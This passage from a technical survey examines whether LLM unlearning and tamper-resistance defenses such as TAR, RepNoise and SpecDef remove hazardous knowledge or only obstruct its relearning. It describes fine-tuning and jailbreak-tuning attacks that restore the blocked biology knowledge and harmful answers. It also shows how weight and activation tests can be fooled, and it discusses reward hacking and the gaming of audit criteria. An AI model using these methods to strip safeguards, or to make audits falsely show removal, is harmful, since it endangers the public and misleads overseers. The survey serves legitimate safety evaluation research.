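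Requiring adaptive attacks did not guarantee good ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose developers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that two existing tests would have exposed the defense in its title. One test plots the loss around an image, and for this defense the surface was spiky and full of local minima. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) still describe robustness testing as often inconsistent, with unverified attack code and uneven computing budgets.

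The same error has since appeared in other fields. Model inversion attacks reconstruct private training data from a model, and developers of defenses kept testing them against fixed attacks with fixed settings. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that simple adaptive changes recovered substantially more private data, so some of the apparent privacy came from weak tests. Zloczower and colleagues make the same criticism of defenses against harmful fine-tuning, which developers have mostly tested against a fixed procedure not adapted to the defense.

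## What returns when the fine-tuning procedure is changed

Since late 2024, several groups have used different fine-tuning procedures to retest defenses whose developers had reported strong resistance. They changed the order of the training data, the learning rate, the training software or the training objective, and the blocked knowledge or harmful answers usually came back.

### Small changes to the same attack

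Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested RepNoise and TAR, the method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning. They attacked the developers' released models, mostly using the kinds of attack that the developers claimed the models could withstand.

Qi and colleagues first changed only the order of the training examples. The RepNoise code had always used the same order, so repeating an attack gave the same result every time. They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

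A later study repeated three attacks from the original TAR paper, each of which trained the model on hazardous biology text for 1,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two failed completely and the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. When each attack was run with five data orders, its highest-scoring run passed 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. All three attacks used a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, one of the two rates in TAR's simulated attacks.

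The published figures for both defenses fell within the range of the five runs. The developers had measured correctly, but they could learn little from one run about how widely the outcomes varied. In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found that the same attack on TAR could succeed from some initializations and fail from others. An attacker who fails can try again, so the attacker's best run matters more for security than the average.

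Qi and colleagues then tried other changes. The warm-up in the table starts a run at a tiny learning rate and raises it over the first steps.

| Change | Defense | Result without the change | Result with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A widely used standard trainer instead of the developers' own code | RepNoise | Varied from run to run | Consistently about as harmful as the undefended model |
| A longer warm-up, then a gradual decline in the learning rate | TAR | Varied widely, with some failed runs | Most of the WMDP-Bio score returned consistently |
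| LoRA instead of training all the weights | TAR | About 45% on WMDP-Bio, as first reported | Safeguard largely broken |
| A different prompt format, with no training | TAR, first release | About 25% on WMDP-Bio | Above 45% |

The learning-rate result also suggests how TAR resists relearning. Under the original schedules, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that these large updates damaged the model before it could relearn. With a gentler start to the schedule, most of the jump disappeared and the loss fell smoothly toward zero, whereas in one of Tamirisa and colleagues' 1,000-step runs it had never fallen below 7. The failed fine-tuning runs resemble the rescaled two-weight model, which diverged because its first step was too long.

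Changing the prompt format exposed suppression rather than obstruction. The usual test compares the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D directly after the question. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's chat format, and the model answered in ordinary sentences. GPT-4o and human readers then identified which option each answer chose. By this measure, the model had much more knowledge of hazardous biology than its 25% score on the usual test suggested.

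Tamirisa and colleagues later released a second version of TAR, because the text they had used to preserve ordinary abilities contained many biology passages. The new model no longer scored higher in the chat format. But it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. If it does poorly on a biology test, the cause may be this general damage rather than a loss of biology knowledge.

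### The same attack at five learning rates

Rosati and colleagues re-tested ten earlier defenses at five learning rates, with three runs at each. The table shows six of the defenses and the untreated model. Each cell gives the average number of steps to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio, or the score reached if the runs did not average 60% within the 510 steps allowed. ELM is the unlearning method that Rosati and colleagues combined with SpecDef.

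| | Starting score | 10⁻⁶ | 5×10⁻⁶ | 8×10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% after 510 | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
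| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

TAR looks most robust when tested at the lowest learning rate. Its score rose by less than two points in 510 steps at that rate, but passed 60% in about 66 steps at ten times the rate. The untreated model needed 93 steps at the lowest rate and 20 at the higher one. The learning rate therefore matters for any model, but it changed the conclusion only for the defended ones.

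Part of TAR's apparent resistance at the lowest rate comes from the step limit. Since the size of AdamW's steps depends mainly on the learning rate, that rate times the number of steps is a rough measure of how far a run can move the weights. For TAR, this product was about 0.0006 at the point of recovery at each of the three middle rates. At 10⁻⁶, 510 steps reach only about 0.0005, so the run ended before the point where the others recovered. For Li and colleagues' method, the same calculation predicts recovery in about 200 steps at the lowest rate, but the model was still short of 60% after 510. Very small steps seem to be less efficient than the calculation implies.

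The starting scores also differ, so the step counts don't rank the methods fairly. The untreated model has to gain only 12 points to reach 60%, while TAR has to gain 31 and ELM about 40. Rosati and colleagues reply that every earlier method reached the target regardless of its starting score, which supports their claim that none of the defenses held.

Gains per step give a better comparison. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the untreated model gained about 15 points in 20 steps (0.7 per step), the ELM model about 42 points in 23 steps (1.8 per step), and the TAR model about 35 points in 66 steps (0.5 per step). Unlearning is unlikely to make a model learn new biology faster than the original, so most of the ELM model's gain was probably recovered knowledge. TAR still slowed learning at 10⁻⁵, but by far less than its result at 10⁻⁶ suggests.

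The averages can also hide failed runs. GradDiff, the simplest form of unlearning, took 223 steps on average at 5×10⁻⁶, with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures match two runs that recovered in 80 steps and one that used all 510. When runs vary this much, small differences in the table mean little, such as the 40 steps for NPO and 43 for NPO with SAM at 10⁻⁵.

The two re-tests probably used different TAR models, and TAR's protection failed in both. Rosati and colleagues list Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base model for the comparison, whereas Qi and colleagues tested a TAR model made from the earlier Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rosati and colleagues also report that optimizers that estimate curvature undid the earlier defenses very easily.

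### Searching many procedures

Changing one setting at a time tests only a few of the procedures an attacker could choose. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, automated the search. They attacked 21 open-weight models, with up to 8 billion weights, in nine ways each. Eight of the attacks were kinds of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal representations instead of its weights. A program tried 40 settings for every pair of model and attack, about 7,500 attempts in total.

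Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defense, including TAR. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that the defenses' developers released, so a poor reimplementation cannot explain the results.

They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which measures whether a model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer is. From each search, they kept the most harmful result that had lost no more than 10% of its score on a general-knowledge test. Without that limit, some of the most harmful models had lost so much ability that they might have been of little use to an attacker.

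For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. The most severe was typically jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning on harmful examples with prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The defended models did no better on this worst-case measure, and Hossain and colleagues conclude that current defenses of this kind largely fail under a systematic search. They also compared models before and after their developers' later training, such as instruction training, which appeared to affect resistance to tampering in opposite directions for the Llama-3 and Qwen3 families.

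The search covered the settings thoroughly but was not adaptive, because it used the same attacks against every model. Zloczower and colleagues designed their attacks around how the defenses work, training the model to keep its ordinary abilities as it regained the harmful behavior. They report that these attacks broke every defense they evaluated.

### Thousands of examples and hundreds of steps

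*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of adversarial fine-tuning. In tests by other researchers, the best defense that Casper and colleagues know of resisted only several hundred steps. Ordinary unlearning has consistently failed within dozens of steps.

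The gap is smaller than these figures make it look, because one counts examples and the other counts training steps, each of which usually processes a batch of examples. With batches of 64, the size in most of Qi and colleagues' TAR attacks, 10,000 examples make about 156 steps. A developer who claims resistance to 10,000 examples and a tester who finds resistance to a few hundred steps may therefore agree. Hossain and colleagues cite the same comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the developers' claims look much stronger than they were.

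Some of the gap between claimed and measured resistance remains when both are counted in training steps. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps in an early version of the TAR paper, according to Qi and colleagues, and to hundreds in the version published at ICLR 2025. In Rosati and colleagues' test, TAR held for 66 to 126 steps at every learning rate above the lowest.

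Casper and colleagues add that defenses that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did in Qi and colleagues' tests. They also note that researchers measure tampering in tokens, steps, compute or effort, with no agreed standard. A run of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attack with a high step count is not necessarily slow or expensive.

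### When a fast return shows that the behavior was still there

Each of these re-tests shows that a defense failed against some fine-tuning procedure. But showing that the model had kept the behavior all along requires comparing it with M₀, a similar model that never had the behavior. If the defended model learns the behavior in far fewer steps than M₀ under the changed procedure, most of what produces the behavior was already in the defended model.

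The inference fails if the tester measures the two models under different procedures. A higher learning rate may make both models learn the behavior faster, so if the baseline was trained at a lower rate, a fast return at a high rate doesn't show that the behavior was still there.

By this standard, Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR with hazardous text are weaker evidence of retention than they first appear. A run of 1,000 steps with 64 passages each shows the model 64,000 passages, counting any repeats. That is enough to teach a good deal, and the re-test included no baseline model that had never seen the material. These runs refute the claim that TAR reliably withstands 1,000 steps, but the model could in principle have learned the knowledge during the attack. Rosati and colleagues' counts are more informative, because at 10⁻⁵ TAR recovered in 66 steps while a model trained on filtered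 data had not reached the target after 510.

The best evidence that the behavior survives comes from fine-tuning on data that does not contain it. Qi and colleagues trained the second version of TAR on the retain set, the text that the defense was supposed to leave alone, and most of the WMDP-Bio score came back. With RepNoise, 100 harmless question-and-answer examples were enough to restore much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. The data could not have taught the model these answers, so whatever produced them must have survived the defense. One weakness of the TAR result is that an earlier retain set contained many biology passages, so the text used for this test may have included some related material.

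A fast return is poor evidence of retention in several situations:

- The behavior is easy to learn. If M₀ also acquires it within a few steps, the two counts are close and the test cannot distinguish the models. Answering harmful requests is an example, because a helpful model with no refusal training does this by default. Hossain and colleagues' results therefore show that refusals do not last, but they don't show that a defense left behind something it claimed to remove.
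- The procedure supplies the answers. Fine-tuning on text that contains the test questions, or close paraphrases of them, can raise a score without drawing on anything the model kept.
- The score measures other abilities too. A data-filtered model can score about 40% on WMDP-Bio without having studied the hazardous material. If a defense pushes a model down to 25% by damaging it generally, the first 15 points of recovery may be a return of ordinary biology and the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.
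- The tester gave the defended model more chances. A search over 40 settings picks out lucky runs. This is fair when the question is whether an attacker could succeed, but a comparison with M₀ is valid only if M₀ gets the same search.

Slow relearning does not settle whether the behavior was removed, since every fine-tuning procedure tried may have met the same obstacle. Qi and colleagues got past TAR's obstacle quickly because they saw in its loss curves that the trouble lay in the first few steps. Varying only the random seed would have shown that the defense was unreliable, but not why.

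None of these re-tests involved reward hacking, where the first of the four problems above is serious. The harmless-data test could transfer to reward hacking better than the others. A tester could fine-tune the corrected model on honest solutions to unrelated problems and check whether it starts rewriting tests again. Honest solutions do not teach cheating, so if the corrected model starts cheating again and a comparable model that never cheated does not cheat after the same training, the corrected model had probably kept the tendency.

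## Tests in weights and activations that tell obstruction from removal

A relearning test consists of fine-tuning, so anything that obstructs fine-tuning also spoils the test. Several groups have instead compared a corrected model's weights with the original's, or looked for traces of the material in its activations. To judge these tests, researchers need models that never held the material, to represent removal, and models that are known to hold it but resist fine-tuning, to represent obstruction. SpecDef can produce the second kind by inflating some singular values and inserting a layer that cancels the change.

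### Models that lack the material

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which never saw the hazardous biology, are a natural reference point, though they can still learn the subject later. One did so at the highest learning rate in the comparison by Rosati and colleagues. The filtered model's results at rates below 10⁻⁵ are not very informative, because even the unfiltered model from the same family needs a rate of at least 10⁻⁵ to learn effectively.

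At the highest rate, 3×10⁻⁵, the filtered model gained about 0.17 points per step on WMDP-Bio, compared with 0.5 for the model unlearned with TAR and 2.3 for the one unlearned with ELM. The filtered model belongs to a different family from the other two, so the threefold gap with TAR is only weak evidence that TAR's model had kept the knowledge. The fourteenfold gap with ELM is much harder to explain unless ELM's model had kept it.

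A second reference point is the model that Lee and colleagues trained from random weights to copy an English-only one. The copies that they damaged with noise and then retrained lie between suppression and removal. If θ stands for a suppressed model's weights, N for the random noise and α for its share, the damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αN

and their distance from θ is α‖N − θ‖. Before the retraining, this distance grows in proportion to the noise, and old capabilities come back more slowly as the noise increases. This suggests using distance as a test for removal.

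### Distance and straight paths

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, measured this distance in image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained ResNet-18, a standard network, on CIFAR-10 and then tried to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a model can usually classify a typical airplane picture correctly without having trained on it. A model retrained without the 500 pictures classified about half of them correctly.

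Distance here is the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes. A model that has lost the pictures should be far from the original, as a retrained one is, while a model that only hides them could be close. The results fit this expectation. Methods that worked on the model's outputs or activations moved the weights little, and fine-tuning restored the forgotten pictures. Methods that shrank the weights during training moved them farther and resisted relearning better. Two new methods moved the weights farthest and resisted relearning best. One added random noise to every weight and then retrained on the retained pictures, and the other rewarded distance from the original. The most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

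Siddiqui and colleagues also tested the straight path between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ. They measured accuracy at points

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ

for t between 0 and 1. Between the original and the retrained model, performance collapsed along the way, which researchers call a loss barrier. The more resistant unlearning methods also produced a barrier, but at least one of the vulnerable ones, SCRUB, did not.

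The barrier predicted resistance to relearning less well than the distance the weights moved did. A model trained specifically to have a barrier had a larger one than the other methods produced, but it resisted relearning less than the models from the two methods that moved the weights farthest.

Distance predicts relearning much less well in language models. Chen and colleagues compared 30 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2 with 1 or 3 billion weights, leaving out collapsed models. The rank correlation between distance and the amount of forgotten material that returned after fine-tuning was −0.36, where −1 would mean that the farther a model had moved, the less returned, without exception. When they excluded their own pruning method, the correlation weakened to −0.10, and among the 3-billion-weight models alone it became slightly positive.

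The distance a method moves a model's weights can be a misleading sign of removal. On the 3-billion-weight model, an older pruning method moved the weights about 127 times as far as NPO did, yet about twice as much of the forgotten material returned. Setting many weights to zero moves the model far from its starting point whether or not those weights matter for the forgotten material. A random change that ruins the model can also move it far.

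Chen and colleagues propose a score based on which weights changed. It is high when the changes fall on weights that matter more for the forgotten text than for the retained text, and its correlation with the return of the forgotten material was −0.78 (−0.74 excluding their method). A weight's gradient is proportional to the signal entering that weight, so if the retained text sends no signal through a weight, fine-tuning on that text can't move it, and an edit there survives.

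This explains why a change can persist, but it doesn't show whether the material is gone. An edit may survive only because the fine-tuning data never reached it, and other data that does could undo it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens when the attacker also trains on the forgotten text, though the score still predicted recovery under that stronger attack.

Both groups judged their measures by how well they predicted relearning. Obstruction slows relearning without removing the behavior, so a measure that predicts resistance to relearning well could be tracking obstruction.

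A developer who can retrain the model might instead measure the unlearned model's distance from the retrained version. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a comparison of unlearning methods for image classifiers, found that this doesn't work well either, because the unlearned models were at similar distances from the retrained one but differed considerably in performance.

### SpecDef moves far without forgetting

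Both weight tests fail on SpecDef. In the earlier example, a matrix stretches one direction by 3, and SpecDef raises this to 30,000, which alone moves the weights by 29,997. In the comparisons by Chen and colleagues, the pruning methods moved whole models by roughly 80 to 460. Judged by distance, SpecDef's model would seem to have lost far more than any of the pruned models, although it computes the same function as before.

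Testing the straight path between the two models gives the same wrong result. To compare them, the tester first gives the original an extra layer that does nothing, so that both have the same shape. Along the stretched direction, the original's two layers multiply the signal by 3 and 1, and SpecDef's multiply it by 30,000 and 1/10,000. Halfway along the path, the layers multiply it by about 15,000 and 0.5, for a total of about 7,500 instead of 3. The model at that point would be useless, so the tester would see a barrier between two models that give identical answers.

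Merging SpecDef's inserted layer back into its neighbor reduces the distance to zero, which correctly shows that the behavior was not removed. A tester who doesn't know to merge the layers could instead use a curved path, raising the factor gradually from 1 to 10,000 and adjusting the inserted layer at each point. The model's answers then stay the same along the whole path.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) uses paths that may bend, but they connect two unlearned models rather than an unlearned model and its original. The loss must stay low on retained data and high on forgotten data along the whole path. A bent path avoids SpecDef's false barrier, but it is weak evidence that two models share knowledge, because standard research on such paths joins networks trained from separate random starting points, which inherited nothing from each other.

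### Probes on activations

A probe is a simple classifier that a tester trains on a model's activations to see what information they carry. SpecDef should not change the score of a probe that reads activations after the inserted layer, because those activations stay the same apart from rounding errors. If a tester applies SpecDef to an unlearned model, the probe's score therefore still shows only whether the unlearning removed the material.

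Rupa and Andy tested whether language models still hold text they have memorized, such as software licenses. A probe trained on one memorized passage and one paraphrase can succeed just by recognizing the words, so they trained it on several pairs and tested it on a pair it had not seen. To succeed, the probe had to detect something that memorized passages have in common.

One experiment used a tiny network, with about 810,000 weights, that had memorized one secret sentence. Five unlearning methods left the probe's accuracy at 1.000, although four of them stopped the network from completing the sentence. In a separate experiment, after edits to different parts of the network, training directly on the secret restored it within one to three steps.

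Both results are weaker than they look. A perfect probe score is almost guaranteed when there is only one secret to distinguish, as Rupa and Andy acknowledge about similar one-secret models. The step counts also lack a comparison with a network that never held the secret, and such a network might learn one short string almost as quickly.

A version with nine secrets gives better evidence, because the probe could be tested on secrets left out of its training. Editing the weights that store the secrets cut the model's probability of completing them from 0.978 to less than 0.0001, but the probe still scored 1.000. Rupa and Andy also trained the model to copy a teacher model that had never memorized the secrets. This student became almost as unlikely as the teacher to complete them, but the probe scored 0.922 on the student's activations and at most 0.661 on the teacher's.

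This student started from the weights that held the secrets. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model, which relearned quickly, also kept its old weights. Training a model to copy a clean model's answers therefore does not remove what its old weights contain.

If the material is gone, the probe should score about as well as it does on a model that never held it, which may be well above chance. On the small language model Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy took the accuracy on memorized passages and subtracted the accuracy of a probe separating two sets of unmemorized paraphrases. The difference averaged 0.323 for the trained model and 0.188 for a copy with random weights. A tester who had only the second number might wrongly conclude that the random copy had memorized something.

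With small samples, a probe can also score high by chance. Most of the Pythia tests used seven memorized passages. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels and kept the best score across several layers, at least one shuffle in twenty reached 0.929, the same score their probe got on the original model's last layer.

The probe may also detect something other than what produces the behavior. When Rupa and Andy erased the direction the probe relied on in one layer, the difference in that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model kept reciting the passages. A high score therefore shows that some trace of memorization remains, but a model with a low score may still be able to recite the passages.

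### Shifts in sensitivity

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look at how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight. They compute the gradient of the loss on a set of texts, square it for each weight, and average over the texts. They then compare these averages before and after unlearning:

shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

where F is the list of averages, one for each weight. They do this for the forgotten text, for related text that the model should retain, and for general text. If unlearning worked precisely, the shift would be large only on the forgotten text.

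One study fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much accuracy they regained on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions. Versions with a larger shift on forgotten text tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65), whereas a test of removal would need a larger shift to go with less recovery.

The 11 models fall into three groups, which largely explain the correlation:

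- Three had hardly changed. They had not forgotten anything, so they had no accuracy to regain, and their shifts were 0.08% or less.
- Five had changed on the forgotten text but still worked on general text. They regained between 6 and 30 percentage points.
- Three had collapsed on all kinds of text, and they regained about one point at most.

The correlation depends heavily on including models that never forgot anything. Among the five models that forgot and still worked, the one that recovered most had the second-smallest shift. Ataee and Triantafillou warn that a large shift does not prove that removal is durable, since suppressing or rerouting the knowledge could also cause one. Their measure is more useful for detecting collapse, since a large shift on general text shows that a model may resist relearning only because it is broken.

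SpecDef-style rescaling would also distort this measure, because gradients, like distance, depend on how the developer stores the function. In the two-weight example, storing u instead of a raises that weight's squared gradient from 1 to 10,000, so the shift exceeds 700,000%, although the model's output is unchanged. The shifts for the twelve methods in the main Llama comparison were all below 22%.

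### How tightly a concept clusters

*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model knows a concept by comparing its activations on pairs of questions. One question names the concept, such as Harry Potter, and the other is a copy with the name replaced. Subtracting the copy's activations from the original's leaves roughly what the name adds. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the concept and scatter if it does not.

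Researchers compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 questions about authors invented for a benchmark, using ten language models. The differences were more spread out for the invented authors in every model. The researchers first chose the layer where each measure best separated the two sets of questions, which makes the result look stronger, but the measures also separated them at a fixed layer at 80% of the model's depth.

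This is one of the few tests whose developers checked it against true ignorance rather than relearning speed. But it compares two subjects within the same model, whereas a test of removal needs to compare a model that has lost its knowledge of Harry Potter with one that was never trained on the books.

Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to get worse at predicting the text it should forget, reduced one model's overlap with the correct answers to zero but barely changed the scatter. In this case the activations were more informative than the answers. Li and colleagues' method, which pushes activations toward a random direction, changed the scatter more.

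More scatter did not reliably mean less recoverable knowledge. Scatter was correlated with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt (−0.51). On related measures, it was correlated with more recovery when an automated search looked for adversarial prompts (0.45) or when the attacker added a vector to the activations (0.48). None of the attacks in the study involved fine-tuning, so whether scatter predicts relearning remains unknown.

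### Facts missing from the fine-tuning data

If forgotten facts return after fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain them, that is evidence the model retained them, as with TAR and RepNoise. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) was an early paper showing that training on similar facts can recover forgotten ones.

Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned image classifiers only on pictures the models were meant to retain, which included none of the forgotten airplanes. For several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%.

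Language models show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the smaller Llama-3.2 on retained text alone. The model unlearned with Li and colleagues' method rose from 0.105 to 0.412 on a score for reproducing forgotten answers, while the score of a model trained without the forgotten text barely changed, from 0.064 to 0.063.

The absence of such a gain is much weaker evidence than its presence. In Rupa and Andy's tiny network, 50 steps on background text did not undo the edit. The edited model's probability of completing the secret never rose above 0.0026, even though direct training restored the secret in three steps or fewer.

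This test also fails when the obstruction affects all data alike. SpecDef makes ordinary fine-tuning diverge on any data, so the forgotten facts will not return and the result looks like removal. A tester can guard against this by also fine-tuning the model on an unrelated task, which a filtered model should learn normally. If the corrected model cannot learn it, its failure to regain the forgotten facts does not show whether it kept them.

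Obstruction aimed only at harmful data is easier to catch, because training on harmless data still works, as it did on the RepNoise model.

### A case that fools the activation tests

Activation tests give the right answer for SpecDef, but other changes to a model can make their results misleading. For example, Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M until the probe could no longer separate memorized passages from controls in the usual way. On the last layer, a newly trained probe got every unseen passage wrong. The information was still there, because reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct, but a tester who looked only at the accuracy of 0.000 might conclude that the memorization was gone.

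Another variant reduced the probe's accuracy in a middle layer to 0.548, even after allowing for reversal. Other kinds of classifier still reached 0.789 in that layer, and accuracy on the last layer was 0.929. So the training hid the information from one kind of probe in some layers.

Probes found almost no hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B after training with Li and colleagues' method, but a few dozen steps of fine-tuning undid the method's effect in Llama-3.1-8B. The models differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the method scrambles activations on hazardous text, so probes should do poorly after it even if later layers keep the knowledge.

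Activation tests show only what a model computes on the inputs it receives, so they can miss facts stored in weights that don't affect those computations.

Suppose a model stores its facts about one subject in a block of weights that outputs zero when its input is zero. A question produces a signal z, which is multiplied by two weights before it enters the block, so the block receives g₁ · g₂ · z. A developer changes both weights from 1 to 0. The block now receives zero, so a probe cannot detect the facts in the block's activations.

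Fine-tuning does not reopen the path either. The gradients for g₁ and g₂ each contain the other weight as a factor, so both gradients are zero. The weights inside the block get no gradient because their input is zero. The model has to relearn the subject through its other weights, as a model that never had it would. If a single weight set to 0 closed the path, fine-tuning could reopen it, because the gradient for that weight need not be zero.

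The facts are still in the model, and setting both weights, g₁ and g₂, back to 1 restores them at once. The weight tests would detect this because the model has moved only √2, about 1.4, from the original. Along the straight path from the original model to the changed one, the signal entering the block shrinks smoothly to zero, with no sudden rise in loss on ordinary text. A small random change to g₁ and g₂ would also let gradients through again.

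Showing that this construction works doesn't require training a model, but it is only an illustration, and trained models may never look like it. SpecDef gives misleading results on the weight tests while leaving the activations unchanged, and the closed path gives misleading results on the activation tests while leaving the weights nearly unchanged, so a claim of removal needs both kinds of evidence. However, an outside tester often has only the released model and can't run the weight tests, which also require the original.

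### Reward hacking, and the tests side by side

None of these experiments concerned reward hacking, and some of the tests would not transfer easily. The scatter test replaces the name of a concept, and a tendency to cheat has no such name. A probe could be trained to separate cheating solutions from honest ones, but it might do just as well on a model that never cheated, since a competent coding model can recognize a rewritten test. The probe's score would suggest that something remained only if it were higher than the score on a model that never cheated.

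Weight tests are more useful when a developer has kept a copy of the model from before it learned to cheat, a reference that most unlearning experiments lack. The developer can check whether correction moved the model toward that copy or only away from the cheating one. Because of SpecDef-style rescaling, this comparison still needs support from the other tests.

In the table, "kept" and "gone" are the conclusions each test points to. "Tested" means an experiment supports the entry. The other entries follow from arithmetic or from how the test works.

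| Test | Ordinary unlearning (mostly kept) | Never had the material (gone) | SpecDef on a model that knows it (kept) | Two closed weights (kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original weights | Kept in image classifiers, unreliable in language models (tested) | Gone | Gone, wrongly | Kept |
| Straight path to the original | Kept in image classifiers (tested) | Gone in image classifiers (tested) | Gone, wrongly | Kept |
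| Probe on activations | Kept in a tiny network, near chance in Zephyr-7B (tested) | Gone in a tiny network (tested) | Kept | Gone, wrongly |
| Shift in sensitivity | No clear answer (tested) | No clear answer | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Scatter of activations | Kept after gradient ascent (tested) | Gone for invented authors (tested) | Kept | Gone, wrongly |
| Return of facts missing from the data | Kept in image classifiers and a small language model (tested) | Gone in both (tested) | No answer, because training fails | Gone, wrongly |

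## Relearning resistance as a criterion that can be gamed

A relearning test needs only the released model and some training data, so it is easy for outside testers to run and an obvious target for developers. But if a developer trains a model to pass the test, the training may slow relearning without removing the behavior, so a pass is weaker evidence that the behavior is gone.

### Goodhart's law

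*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that any "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) cites the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reward hacking, for example, a model raises its score without doing the task.

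David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which this happens, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes them. All four can affect relearning tests:

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score also tends to choose a large error. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. A developer who tries many unlearning methods and keeps the one whose model relearns slowest may partly be keeping a lucky data order.
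- Extremal: the link between measure and goal changes at extreme values. Missing knowledge can slow relearning only to about the pace of a model that never had the knowledge, so a much longer delay must have another cause.
- Causal: measure and goal go together, but changing the measure does not change the goal. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), longer answers are often better because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.
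- Adversarial: someone deliberately games the measure, such as a developer who wants a model to pass an audit.

The causal kind matters most here. Removal makes relearning slow, but making relearning slow does not remove anything.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treats the measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, optimizing the measure does little harm. But if very large discrepancies are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, then among the top scores, higher scores are associated with worse results. Relearning delay probably resembles the second case. Removing the behavior can delay relearning only up to a limit, while a developer can make a rescaling factor as large as the weights' number format allows. Someone who picked the model that relearned most slowly from a mixed group would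 therefore tend to pick one whose training had obstructed relearning without removing the behavior.

### The argument, claim by claim

The case against using relearning resistance as a criterion has three steps:

1. Before anyone trained models to relearn slowly, removal was the main cause of slow relearning.
2. Training a model to relearn slowly can slow it without removing the behavior.
3. Slow relearning after such training is therefore weaker evidence of removal.

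The claim that slow relearning used to come mainly from removal holds only if the tester trains the model properly. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, too low a learning rate made even ordinary unlearning look like removal. General damage to the model can have the same effect.

SpecDef shows that slow relearning without removal is possible, because it blocked fine-tuning on a model that already knew the material. It doesn't show that training for resistance is likely to have this result, since such training could also remove the behavior. The outcome depends on which is easier to reach. Obstruction looks easier, because SpecDef takes seconds, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had to train models from scratch to be sure the models lacked the hazardous material.

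Hossain and colleagues tested what happens when developers tune defenses against a weak attack. They searched 40 settings for the strongest version of a deliberately weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. They then tuned Booster and a version of TAR against that attack on three models, and repeated the search with both weak and full-strength attacks. The tuned defenses generally held up better against the weakened attack, and the models lost less of their ordinary ability. But no defense in the collection withstood the full-strength attacks. These defenses protect refusals, so the experiment does not show whether a model kept particular knowledge. It does show that tuning can improve a defense's score on the tuning test without much changing its result on a harder test.

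### How much the evidence weakens

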